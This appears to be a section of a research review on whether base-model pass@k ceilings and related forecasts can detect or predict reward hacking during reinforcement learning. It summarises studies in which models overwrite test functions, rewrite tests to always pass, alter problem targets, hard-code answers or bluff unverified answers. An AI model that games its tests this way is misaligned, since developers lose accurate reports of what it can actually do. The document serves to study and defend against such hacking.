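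Testing a model on similar problems outside the training set can help to distinguish learning from memorisation. The trained *Manufactoria* model passed such a test. In the run by Chen and colleagues, however, training reward kept rising after accuracy on MATH-500 had levelled off. They conclude that the model was becoming more reliable on problems it had already learned to solve, but memorised answers could produce the same gap.

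### How many false alarms to expect

The share of zero-pass problems that become solvable varies widely.

| Study | Base model | k | Zero-pass problems | Became solvable | Problems tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, epoch 2 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 256 | 265 | 70 (26%) | Held out |
| Chen and colleagues, epoch 20 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 256 | 265 | 38 (14%) | Held out |
| Cai and colleagues | Five models | 256 | 538 | 226 (42%) | Held out |
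| Cai and colleagues | Three Qwen models | 256 | 262 | 142 (54%) | Training |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 128 | 100 | 100 (100%) | Held out |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen, Llama and Gemma models | 128 | – | 22.6% | Held out |
| Wu and colleagues, ProRL version 2 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | At least 1,024 | 841 | 48 (6%) | Benchmarks |

None of these percentages can be used as a false-alarm rate, because most come from problems outside the training set and the studies count success differently. Wang and colleagues required a success rate of at least 12.5%, while Chen and colleagues required only one correct answer. Measuring a false-alarm rate would require accepted rollouts on zero-pass training problems and a trusted grader to confirm that each one was honest.

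In Cai and colleagues' experiments, each model had 1,948 training problems, of which 77, 21 and 44 went from zero-pass to solvable in the three models. If the solutions were honest, the single-problem check could have raised false alarms on roughly 1% to 4% of the training set. Ordinary RLVR might cause fewer false alarms, because the model would not have a teacher's solutions to learn from.

False alarms are most likely when k is small, when problems have many dependent steps, and when a curriculum prepares the model for problems it could not solve before. The effect of long training is less clear. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, fewer zero-pass problems were solvable at epoch 20 than at epoch 2, but half of all zero-pass problems were solvable at one or more checkpoints. One accepted rollout is enough to trigger an alarm, so the number of flagged problems can keep growing even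 while the model is losing abilities.

The whole-set version is safer in most of these settings if k is large. It fails badly when the training set consists mainly of problems the base model cannot solve at all, as with the *Manufactoria* puzzles.

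## Training experiments with exploitable verifiers

Training without reward hacking can also push reward above the base model's pass@k ceiling, so the check is useful only if hacking does so much more often. In several experiments, researchers trained models against a verifier with a known loophole and recorded both the reward and the true success rate. None published a full pass@k curve for the base model on the training problems. Whether the check would have detected the hacking therefore depends on how high the ceiling could have been and whether the base model already used the loophole.

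### A test function that the model can overwrite

In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on 992 medium and hard LeetCode programming problems to study hacking in a controlled setting. A function called run_tests() checks each solution, but the model's code can replace it by defining its own run_tests(). The prompt refers to the function by name but does not mention that the model can overwrite it.

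Before training, only 0.09% of Qwen3-4B's responses were hacks or attempted hacks. The model found the loophole after 80 to 100 of the 200 training steps. After training, about 79% of its responses to held-out problems were hacks, and another 14% were correct solutions that also overwrote the tests. The verifier would therefore accept about 93% of responses, although only about 14% were correct. Models trained without the loophole almost never hacked.

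If the training reward reached a similar level, the whole-set check would have flagged the run at any k where the ceiling was below 93%. Wong and colleagues report only the base model's average success rate on the training problems, about 20%, which is compatible with almost any ceiling.

The check could also detect hacking late. Suppose the ceiling was 70% and honest solutions contributed 20 points of reward. Hacks would have to make up half of all rollouts before the reward passed the ceiling. Even at a reward of 93%, the excess over the ceiling would establish only that at least 23% of rollouts were hacks, when the actual rate was 73%.

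The single-problem version could react sooner. Each training step has 256 rollouts, so an attempted-hack rate of 0.09% means about one attempt every four or five steps from the start. The first successful hack on a zero-pass problem would raise an alarm, perhaps long before hacking became common. But on problems this hard, rare correct solutions could raise many false alarms during the same period.

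A developer would also have to convert the logged reward into a pass rate. A response earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for correct formatting. If every response is formatted correctly, an average reward of 2.0 means that 50% of responses passed the tests, even though 2.0 is 57% of the maximum reward of 3.5.

Two 2026 workshop papers extend this work. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* adds a medical chat environment that partly rewards the model for being sycophantic. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* adds a biography-writing environment where the model can gain reward by making things up. Qwen3-4B learned to hack the reward in both environments. A partial reward for sycophancy has no natural pass mark, so a developer would have to choose a threshold before measuring pass@k.

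### How rare hacks inflate the ceiling

If the verifier with the loophole also grades the base model's samples, successful hacks count as passes in the ceiling. If the 0.09% rate were the same for every problem and every attempted hack passed, hacks alone would give a pass@k of 1 − 0.9991^k, or about 21% at k = 256 and 60% at k = 1,024.

Many of those passes would fall on problems that the base model can solve anyway. If the honest ceiling is C and hacks alone give a pass@k of h, the verifier's ceiling is roughly

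1 − (1 − C)(1 − h).

For example, if the honest ceiling were 60% at k = 256, hacks would raise the total by only about eight points, to 68%. The table shows how high the honest ceiling would have to be for the check not to flag a reward of 93%.

| k | Pass@k from hacks alone | Honest ceiling needed for silence |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.4% | 92.9% |
| 256 | 20.6% | 91.2% |
| 1,024 | 60.2% | 82.4% |
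| 4,096 | 97.5% | 0% |

Hacks this rare hardly change the result of the check for k up to 256. Once k reaches about 3,000, hacks alone raise the ceiling above 93%, regardless of how well the model can do without them. Setting k to the number of rollouts per problem so far would avoid most of this inflation. By step 100, each problem has had about 26 rollouts on average, and at k = 26 hacks alone give a pass@k of only 2.3%.

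Both assumptions probably exaggerate the effect. If all the attempts fell on a tenth of the problems, hacks alone would give a pass@k of at most 10%. If only one attempt in ten passed, hacks alone would give about 9% at k = 1,024 instead of 60%.

The 0.09% hack rate is also uncertain. Wong and colleagues evaluate models with ten samples on each of 113 test problems, for a total of 1,130 responses. If the rate comes from that evaluation, it reflects a single hacked response, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.002% to 0.5%. Over that range, hacks alone could give a pass@256 of anywhere from 0.6% to 72%. A developer would need far more than 1,130 samples to correct the ceiling for hacks.

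Other models hack much more often before such training. *HACKTRACE* (2026), which describes a method for detecting hacking in code generation, reports that 22.9% of Qwen3-14B's responses to the training problems attempted a shortcut, with 16 responses collected per problem. If those attempts were spread evenly across the problems and all passed, the verifier's ceiling would be at least 98% at k = 16.

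The same researchers ran ordinary GRPO five times on a smaller model. In four runs, the trained model passed the visible tests on 93% to 98% of the held-out problems but passed the full tests on only 1.7% (one in 60). If the smaller model behaved similarly before training, a check using the verifier's ceiling would probably have missed all four.

### Hacking that displaces correct code

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B the same kind of access to the tests on LeetCode problems. Hacking developed in three phases, with the same pattern in all five runs of each model:

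1. From the very first step, many rollouts rewrote the tests. Most of the rewritten tests still contained assertions, which the model's own solution then failed, so the hacks earned little reward.
2. Between about steps 10 and 25, the models mostly went back to trying to solve the problems, with little success.
3. After about step 25, they returned to rewriting the tests, but now replaced the checks with print statements that could not fail. These hacks soon dominated training.

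The ceiling check would have missed most of the first phase, because failed hacks do not raise the reward. A developer who read the rollouts could have noticed the problem at step one.

After training, 99.9% of Phi-4-mini's responses and 78.9% of Llama's were hacks when the models could still rewrite the tests. When they could not, Phi-4-mini solved only 1.2% of LeetCode problems and Llama 1.9%, compared with 15.2% and 6.8% for the same models trained without the loophole. The loss was smaller on HumanEval, where Phi-4-mini scored 57.3% after training with the loophole and 68.2% after training without it. The models therefore kept much of their general coding ability, but may have largely stopped using it on problems like those in training.

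With a trusted grader, the whole-set check would almost certainly have flagged Phi-4-mini at any practical k. The base model would have had to solve at least 99.9% of the problems within k tries to avoid being flagged, but even honest training brought it to only 15.2% on a single try. The check would probably have flagged Llama too, but Wu and Tang do not report pass@k for either base model.

Measuring pass@256 with the exploitable verifier might have given the opposite result. Phi-4-mini and Llama models trained without the loophole still hacked in 2.5% and 1.9% of responses, respectively, when they later had the chance. If the base models hacked successfully at those rates on every problem, hacks alone would give a pass@256 of 99.8% for Phi-4-mini and 99.3% for Llama. The check would then probably not have flagged Llama's hacked run, and Phi-4-mini's reward would have been about level with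 the ceiling.

### Hacks learned before reinforcement learning

A model can also learn a hack during fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Countdown-Code* with an arithmetic game. The model must combine a set of numbers to reach a target, using each number once. It can edit both its solution file and the file containing the test. The training reward depends on whether the test passes, while a separate program checks the answer against the original problem.

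In one example, the numbers are 6, 83, 96 and 10 and the target is 57. A solution exists, since 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10 = 57. A trained Qwen2.5-3B model failed to find it, changed the target to 175 and submitted 96 + 83 + 6 − 10.

Khalifa and colleagues first applied reinforcement learning directly to eight instruction-tuned or coding models. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack, and their true reward stopped improving when they did. The other six got better at the game itself. About 60% of the final Qwen2.5-3B model's responses were hacks, all of which changed the target.

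They then fine-tuned the six other models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept only solutions that passed the test, but about 1.2% of these were hacks, because o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it could not find an answer. The fine-tuned models hardly hacked at first. During reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B started hacking within 100 steps, and their hacking rates peaked at 80% to 90%. The other models hacked much less, and Llama-3.1-8B almost never did.

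In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B hacked in 85% of responses at a sampling temperature of 1, and in 96% when it always chose the most likely token. It nearly always rewrote the test to return True. When the researchers removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data and repeated the training, the model hardly hacked and its true reward reached about 78%.

The ceiling check is hard to apply to these results, because the base model here is the fine-tuned one. If it reproduced hacks at the 1.2% rate in its training data, evenly across problems, hacks alone would give a pass@256 of 95%. Honest solutions would raise the verifier's ceiling further, probably too high for the hacked run to exceed. Measuring the ceiling before fine-tuning would exclude those hacks, but also any legitimate skills the model learned from o4-mini.

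A trusted grader might not have helped much either. The run without hacks in its fine-tuning data reached 78% on single tries, so the honest pass@k at large k was probably at least that high. A reward of 100% would then exceed the ceiling by at most 22 points, even if nearly every response was a hack. If the model could solve almost every problem in 256 tries, the check would not detect the hacking. Qwen2.5-7B could play the game honestly, but its true reward fell as it switched to rewriting the test. The ceiling check is poorly suited to detecting this kind of hacking, in which a model stops solving problems it could solve.

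Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of hacks in the fine-tuning set while keeping its size at 2,000 examples. With 5% hacks, Qwen2.5-3B's hacking rate levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's at about 40%. With 10% or 20%, both reached roughly 45% to 52%. Raising the share of hacks increased later hacking, but it would presumably also have raised the pass@k ceiling measured with the verifier, so the check would be least likely to flag the most contaminated model.

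The hacking also spread to other tasks. Among HumanEval solutions that passed the visible tests, a language-model judge classed 3% as hacks for the original Qwen2.5-7B and 38% after both stages of training. These hacks took a different form, and some simply returned the expected answers from the visible tests. If a developer next trained the model on ordinary coding problems, a pass@k ceiling measured on the current model could include many such hacks, while one measured on the original model would include few.

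### Lists of labels instead of rules

In the experiments above, the model tampers with the test or the problem. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied a hack that leaves the verifier untouched. Their puzzles describe several trains and say which ones go east. The model has to find a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier checks only whether the answer labels each train correctly, so the model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name.

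To detect these lists, they rename the trains and rerun the same answer. A real rule still works, but a list of the old names fails. This test can serve as a trusted grader for this particular hack, and a developer could use it to regrade the base model's existing samples.

Two copies of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model were trained for about 500 steps, one rewarded by the ordinary verifier and the other by the stricter version with renamed trains. The first copy's scores on the two verifiers rose together until about step 250. Its ordinary score then kept rising while its stricter score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. The second copy's two scores stayed almost equal throughout.

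If the scores mainly reflect passes worth 10 points, about 35% of the first copy's final rollouts were hacks. Helff and colleagues do not report the starting model's pass@k, so we cannot tell whether the whole-set check would have fired. A true alarm could have come at the earliest around step 250, when the scores separated.

A small sample could easily miss this hack in a base model. The released Olmo 3 model of the same size, which had already been through RLVR, tried each of 1,000 benchmark tasks once and never listed labels. But that result is compatible with a rate of up to 0.3%, which would give a pass@256 of about 54% if the rate were the same on every task.

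GPT-5 mini also produced more such lists when it reasoned more: none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. A ceiling measured with a short token limit could therefore miss hacks as well as correct solutions. That would make a later alarm more likely, but for a reason unrelated to what the model learned in training.

### Leaky tests that training does not exploit

Gupta and Joshi distinguish errors that a model can learn to trigger from those it cannot, and they put the leaky MBPP tests in the second group. That example comes from the study *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, which reports enough detail to estimate the ceiling on training reward.

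The experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model on 250 MBPP tasks. The reward came from the original tests, about three per task, in one set of runs and from about 105 extra tests per task in the other. Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. On held-out tasks, the models trained on the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher, and the results ruled out a difference of more than about 0.75 points with 95% confidence.

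Averaged over training, the original tests accepted about 58.8% of rollouts. About 50.0% of all rollouts also passed the extra tests, and 8.8% passed only the original ones. An audit of all 2,821 responses that passed only the original tests found that 47.6% were actually wrong, so hacks, including honest mistakes, contributed only about four percentage points of reward.

Before training, the study drew 16 base-model samples per task. At least one passed the original tests on 229 of the 250 tasks, so the verifier's pass@16 was 91.6%, almost 33 points above the average training reward. On 152 of those 229 tasks, every sample that passed the original tests also passed the extra ones. A trusted grader that required passing both sets of tests would therefore have given a pass@16 of at least 60.8% (152 of 250). The average reward was below both ceilings, so the whole-set check would probably not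 have flagged the run.

The single-problem version of the check might have done better. On some tasks, every base-model sample that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. These tasks would be zero-pass problems under a grader that required both sets of tests, but not under the original tests alone. In training groups on these tasks that contained both accepted and rejected rollouts, 94.6% of the accepted rollouts failed the extra tests. Most alarms there would therefore have flagged responses worth reviewing, though the extra tests also reject some correct code.

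The hacks were hard to detect partly because the base models already made the same mistakes. In 11 cases, a particular wrong output kept earning reward. In nine of them, that output was at least as common in fresh samples from the base models as it was after training, counting only samples that passed the original tests and failed the extra ones.

By contrast, Gupta and Joshi cite an arithmetic experiment in which the verifier wrongly rewarded responses for containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when training used a correct verifier. The trigger was easy to reproduce and worked on any problem. If the base model had some chance of writing the word on every problem, its pass@k under the faulty verifier would approach 100% at large k, and the ceiling check would miss even this collapse.

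A pass@k ceiling can be useless from the start if the verifier checks too little, because the base model's easy passes also count toward the ceiling and the training reward cannot rise above it. In one run for *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, the verifier checked only the model's decision, not its explanation. The reward reached 100% almost immediately because the model already gave the right decisions. In 137 of 150 steps, every rollout in a group had the same score and the model learned nothing. The true reward, which measures the quality of the explanation, drifted from 0.731 to 0.714.

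### Which runs would have raised an alarm

The table's final rewards for the three LeetCode runs and the two Countdown-Code runs come from evaluations after training, so the verdicts rest on the assumption that training reward ended at a similar level. Where the researchers report only the share of hacks, the reward is at least that share.

| Experiment | Base model's success rate | Final reward | True reward | Whole-set verdict |
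|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Pass@1 about 20%; pass@k unpublished | About 93% | About 14% | Alarm if the ceiling was below 93% |
| Wu and Tang, Phi-4-mini | Pass@k unpublished | At least 99.9% | 1.2% without test access | Alarm almost certain with a trusted grader; unclear with the verifier |
| Wu and Tang, Llama-3.2-3B | Pass@k unpublished | At least 78.9% | 1.9% without test access | Alarm likely with a trusted grader; unclear with the verifier |
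| Khalifa and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B, reinforcement learning only | Pass@k unpublished | At least 60% | At most 40% | Unknown |
| Khalifa and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on some hacks | Pass@k unpublished | At least 85% | At most 15% | Unknown; probably silent with the verifier at k = 256 |
| Helff and colleagues, Olmo 3 7B | Pass@k unpublished | About 3.5 points out of 10 above true reward | Levelled off around step 250 | Unknown |
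| *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | Pass@16 of 91.6% with the original tests | About 58.8%, averaged over training | About 50.0%, averaged over training | Probably silent |

The clearest alarms depend on a trusted grader, which is easier to build for a known loophole. Each of these research teams knew what to look for, but a developer who had found the overwritable test function would fix it. General precautions, such as running the base model's samples with a read-only copy of the tests, could still help against unknown loopholes. That would stop samples that pass by rewriting the tests from counting toward the ceiling, but not those that pass because of hard-coded answers or ordinary bugs.

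The difficulty of the training problems also affects hacking and the pass@k check. When Wu and Tang replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones, Phi-4-mini kept solving them without hacking, although Llama still returned to hacking. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* likewise reports that including easier problems can reduce hacking. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, from 50 down to 10, and hacking took over sooner in both models as the limit fell.

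Hacking therefore seems most likely to take over on problem sets where honest reward is scarce. These sets also tend to have low honest ceilings, which leaves a hacked run more room to exceed the ceiling and trigger an alarm. But honest learning can trigger the same alarm when the base model almost never succeeds, as happened with the *Manufactoria* puzzles.

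## Predicting hacking by sampling the model before training

The pass@k ceiling depends only on whether any of the base model's samples on each problem passed. The same samples also show how often the model hacks, which hacks the verifier accepts, and how hacks score compared with honest attempts at the same problem. Several 2026 studies use this information to forecast hacking before training. When the base model already produces the hack, these forecasts are usually more useful than the ceiling.

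### Common hacks spread first

The simplest forecast uses only the hack's starting frequency. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), researchers at Prime Intellect, which hosts reinforcement learning runs, asked a one-billion-parameter Llama model for stories about an ancient forest. They secretly rewarded a different word in each run. The third column below is calculated from the second using the usual pass@k formula.

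| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Chance that 256 base-model samples include it | Steps until half of stories contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 100% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 100% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 98% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 70% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 55% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 33% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Training sharpened these hacks just as it sharpens correct solutions. A ceiling at k = 256 would almost certainly have counted the words that spread fastest. "Tuesday" spread the slowest, and it is the only word that would probably have been missing from the base model's samples, which would have let the single-problem check flag it.

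The lowest frequencies are imprecise. All six frequencies match whole-number counts out of 640 stories, so the figure for "Tuesday" probably comes from a single story, and its 95% confidence interval would run from 0.004% to 0.87%. But Khalifa and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their arithmetic game, where hacking began earlier when the fine-tuning data contained a higher share of hacks.

But starting frequency isn't enough to predict the timing. Prime Intellect also rewarded the word "silver" in writing tasks with formatting rules, and varied only how the rules counted towards the reward. When a response had to satisfy every rule, which the model almost never managed, half of responses contained "silver" by step 38. When the model got partial credit for seven rules and could improve steadily, reaching half took 77 steps.

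### Which loophole takes over

A verifier may have several loopholes, and a model does not always find the most obvious one first during training. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics problems, with another language model as the verifier. Such verifiers sometimes accept junk, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer. To make these hacks common enough to study, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers mixed with 14 kinds of junk.

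Before reinforcement learning, they measured how often the model wrote each kind of hack and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied these two rates by the number of rollouts per step to get the expected number of rewarded hacks per step, which they call exposure.

In one later run with 256 rollouts per step and only two kinds of junk, 2.1% of responses claimed that "advanced algorithms" had confirmed the answer. The judge accepted this claim 61% of the time, so its exposure was 3.3. The judge accepted vague appeals to theorems 90% of the time, but only 0.6% of responses made one, so their exposure was about 1.4. The claim about algorithms took hold first, at step 60.

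Exposure also correctly identified which hack took hold first in all 12 main runs where one did. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified it in six of them, and how often the model produced each hack identified it in two. The 12 runs started from only three fine-tuned models, but exposure was also correct in all six runs of the two-junk design, each of which started from a different model.

The ceiling check would probably have missed all of these hacks. In the main runs, no hack took hold with an exposure below 1.92, which corresponds to accepted hacks in 0.75% of responses. If hacks at that rate were equally common on every problem, they alone would give a verifier pass@256 of 85%. A trusted grader would not have helped either, because hacks took hold only on a set of harder problems that the original model had each solved once or twice in eight tries. A trusted ceiling based on those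 eight samples would already be 100%.

Problem difficulty matters because GRPO scores each response relative to its group. On the harder problems, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses early in training, which gave an accepted hack an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easier problems, they accepted 61% to 67%, the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8, and no hack became common.

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) forecast hacking directly from these advantages. They sample the starting model, apply the penalties that a planned audit would impose, and add up the advantages of the hacked responses. A negative total means that the first updates should make hacking rarer. The sign correctly predicted whether the audits would suppress hacking in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had registered the prediction beforehand. About a quarter of responses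 were already hacks when these runs started, so the result is weak evidence about hacks that are still rare. The size of the total also did not predict which audit design would work best.

Timing is harder to predict from one experiment to another. Lyu and colleagues found that the step at which a hack took hold was roughly inversely proportional to its exposure. In Wong and colleagues' LeetCode experiment, 0.09% of responses before training were hacks or attempted hacks, or about 0.23 per step. At that rate, the fitted formula predicts that the hack would take hold around step 1,300, but the model found the loophole after 80 to 100 steps. Even with a starting rate of 0.5%, the top of the confidence interval, the formula predicts about step 220.

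### Whether honest attempts pay better

A hack also competes with the honest attempts it would replace. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies rewards that are given for one answer without checking it. Suppose a model must say whether a program is correct. It can call the program buggy and give an input that makes it fail, which a test can confirm. It can also call the program correct. No set of tests can fully confirm that answer, so it is always rewarded, even when the program is buggy and the answer is a bluff.

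Let b be the pay for the bluff, r the pay for a successful honest attempt, and p the probability that an honest attempt succeeds. If k of the n responses in a group are bluffs, the expected advantage of a bluff is

(n − k)(b − pr)/n.

Training therefore favours honest attempts when pr is greater than b, whatever the mix of responses in the group. This assumes the algorithm does not divide by the group's standard deviation. Standard GRPO does divide by it, which moves the threshold.

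Most of the experiments use logic puzzles in which a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model decides whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. The model can bluff by claiming that the statement follows without proving it. When the statement does not follow, an honest attempt says so and lists everything that does follow. A program can check this answer.

In one case, a successful honest attempt earned 1.39 times the reward of a bluff. The base model's honest attempts succeeded 66% of the time, so they were worth 0.66 × 1.39 = 0.92 on average, compared with 1 for a bluff. In a group with four of each, the mean reward is 0.96, so the average advantage is +0.04 for bluffs and −0.04 for honest attempts. Bottman and Oblomkov also trained a second version of the model with a reward given only for answers with valid proofs or lists. Its success rate was 77%, which made an honest attempt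 worth 1.07 on average. All three runs from this version were still 78% to 82% honest after 160 steps, while the three from the base model were 20% to 47% honest.

The relative value of honest attempts and bluffs can change during training because honest attempts improve with practice. But as bluffs become more common, the model makes fewer honest attempts to learn from, so the outcome depends on whether honest attempts improve enough before bluffs crowd them out. On an easier set of puzzles, honest attempts started with a 77% success rate and were worth 0.95 times as much as bluffs. In all four runs, the share of honest attempts fell to between 6% and 48% before recovering to between 68% and 85%. By then the success rate had risen to about 87%, which made honest attempts worth more than bluffs.

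To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a control that rewarded honest attempts at random. The average reward was the same at the start, but the model could not increase it by getting better. All four control runs collapsed into bluffing. With the normal checker and a starting ratio of 0.93, one of two runs recovered. So close to the threshold, the base model's success rate can only be used to estimate the probability of a collapse.

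The ceiling could not have predicted or detected the collapse in the worked case. Switching completely from honest attempts to bluffs would raise the average reward on these puzzles from 0.92 to 1.00, which is still below the 1.39 that the best of eight base-model responses would nearly always receive. A ceiling measured with a trusted grader would also be near 100%, since the base model succeeds in about two of every three honest attempts. The average success rate is more informative here than pass@k because the danger is that the model stops doing something it can already do.

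### Hacks that accompany correct work

Some hacks can coexist with correct work. Gupta and Joshi say that the damage from a trigger, a feature that makes the verifier accept any response, depends on its initial frequency multiplied by its "conditional advantage". They take this from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), which reports the arithmetic experiment where the word "python" earned reward.

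Conditional advantage is the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would get from a *correct* verifier. It is positive when those responses tend to be right more often than other responses to the same problem. A developer with a trusted grader can measure it before training.

Egashira and colleagues measured it for three-word phrases in 9,216 responses from a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. They then trained 51 copies, each with a different phrase as the trigger. They give details for four:

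| Trigger phrase | Responses containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The survey's product does not correctly rank the four phrases by final accuracy. The phrase with the most negative product ended with the lowest accuracy, but the phrase with the next most negative product ended with the highest. Egashira and colleagues treat frequency and conditional advantage as separate factors, which fits these results better. "Reason step by" was common and associated with wrong answers, and the model came to repeat the prompt instead of solving the problem. "Let me verify" was also associated with wrong answers but was rarer, and it disappeared. The two phrases with positive values spread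 along with correct reasoning. Once nearly every response contained the trigger, wrong answers also earned full reward, and accuracy stopped improving.

Gupta and Joshi also say that models don't exploit a trigger that works only half the time because its conditional advantage is too low. But that advantage depends on a correct verifier, so it does not change with how often the trigger works. Competition between honest attempts and bluffs may be a better explanation. When "python" earned reward 80% of the time, a Qwen model began to collapse but started recovering after about step 100. The same model reached 86% accuracy with a correct verifier, so honest arithmetic could eventually earn more reward than the trigger.

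In these experiments, the OLMo model's pass@16 before training was 75.8% with a correct verifier. Training with a correct verifier raised its accuracy on a single try to 93.5%, about 18 points above that ceiling, so the check would have raised a false alarm. With a verifier that accepted roughly correct answers, almost every rollout earned reward, but only 51% to 54% of answers were right. The reward was about 24 points above the ceiling, so the check would have raised an alarm there too. A developer who saw only the reward and the ceiling would have had little basis for telling the runs apart.

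### Simulating a training run

*SimHack* predicts when hacking will become dominant in a planned run. It defines this onset as the first step at which at least half of rollouts are hacks. Its dataset contains 325 runs on LeetCode problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The runs covered 33 training recipes, which differed in model size, problem order, rollouts per problem, learning rate and other settings.

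The runs covered two loopholes. One let the model overwrite the test function, as in Wong and colleagues' environment. The other let it hard-code the answers to the examples shown in the prompt, because the verifier also accepted code that passed only those examples.

Before training, the researchers sampled the model 1,024 times on each problem for the first loophole and 256 times for the second. They labelled every response "correct", "hack" or "other". For the first loophole, "hack" includes failed attempts to rewrite the tests and working solutions that came with harmful tests, so the hack rate differs from the share of reward that comes from hacks.

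The simulator starts with each problem's mix of the three labels and repeats three operations:

1. Draw rollouts for the problems scheduled in that step, using their current mix of labels.
2. Score each rollout against the others on the same problem, as GRPO does.
3. Use the scores to update the mix on every problem, including problems not scheduled in that step.

For correct responses and hacks alike, the update is roughly

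new Δ = (1 + ηA)Δ + ηb,

where Δ is the change since the start of training in the log odds of that label relative to "other". The factor η follows the learning rate, A strengthens or weakens existing changes, and b adds new ones. A and b depend on the sampled rollouts. The researchers used completed runs to learn how success or hacking on one problem affects the others.

The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and tested it on eight recipes for the larger one, with ten real runs per recipe. Its prediction of the median onset was off by 11.3% on average. When they used five real runs of a recipe to predict the other five, the average error was 23.5%. One recipe contributed an error of zero to both averages, probably because hacking never became dominant and the researchers then counted the last step as the onset. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9%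 and 26.9%.

A higher initial hack rate did not always mean an earlier onset, and some models that hacked more before training took substantially longer to reach the halfway mark. Raising the number of rollouts per problem could make onset earlier for the same starting model, probably because a larger group is more likely to include a rare hack for training to reinforce. Training on the easiest problems first also led to earlier hacking than many other orders. The researchers suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when few correct solutions compete with the hacks.

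The eight recipes shared a base model and a set of problems, so a ceiling at a fixed k could not have ranked them. Setting k to the number of rollouts per problem so far might mislead, because more rollouts would raise the ceiling and make an alarm less likely, even though they can also make hacking start earlier.

The researchers used the simulator's forecasts to choose four problem orders, and in real training hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders. However, the simulator needs a detector for the hack and several earlier runs in the same environment, so it suits a developer who knows about a loophole but cannot easily close it. It has not been tested on a hack that nobody had labelled.

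### Hacks missing from the samples

Hack counts provide little basis for a forecast when the base model's samples contain no hacks, the opposite weakness to that of a ceiling graded by the verifier.

A hack that is absent or rare in samples taken before training sometimes fails to take hold during training. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model, it never wrote the word during training, and its accuracy rose much as it did with a correct verifier. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, only 19 of the original model's 174,760 responses contained any of the 14 kinds of junk. In the control runs, where the fine-tuning data had no junk, no hack took hold within 300 steps.

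EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a similar failure to produce hacking. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, and put hints about the exploits in the problem descriptions. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution that had bugs but passed weak tests.

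Whether a model hacks depends on its prompt as well as its ability. After fine-tuning on some of the exploits, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35% of the remaining ones when told to look. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits about 25% of the time, and Qwen less than 5%. A developer who wants to forecast hacking should therefore sample the model with the actual training prompt, because asking it to find exploits can make hacking look far more likely than it is. Smaller Qwen3 models did learn to hack in the LeetCode experiments, by overwriting tests.

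A hack that is missing from thousands of samples can still become common. In a follow-up study, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on examples of some exploits and tested several checkpoints on other exploits. Four kinds of exploit did not appear in about 4,000 samples at each of the first three checkpoints, but the model used them 44% of the time by the last checkpoint. Because the model was fine-tuned on exploits, the study does not show how quickly reinforcement learning would have found them.

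The researchers tried to detect such hacks earlier by starting the model's reasoning with text that led towards an exploit, then correcting for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. At the first checkpoint, this method estimated the overall exploit rate at about three in a billion, while ordinary sampling gave about three in 10,000. The early exploits mostly seemed accidental and followed ordinary reasoning, so text about cheating poorly represented how they arose. The trend in the estimates still correctly separated the exploits that later became common from those that did not, but this was a fairly easy test because most of the negative cases came from models that had never trained on exploits.

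## Measuring the ceiling and following up an alarm

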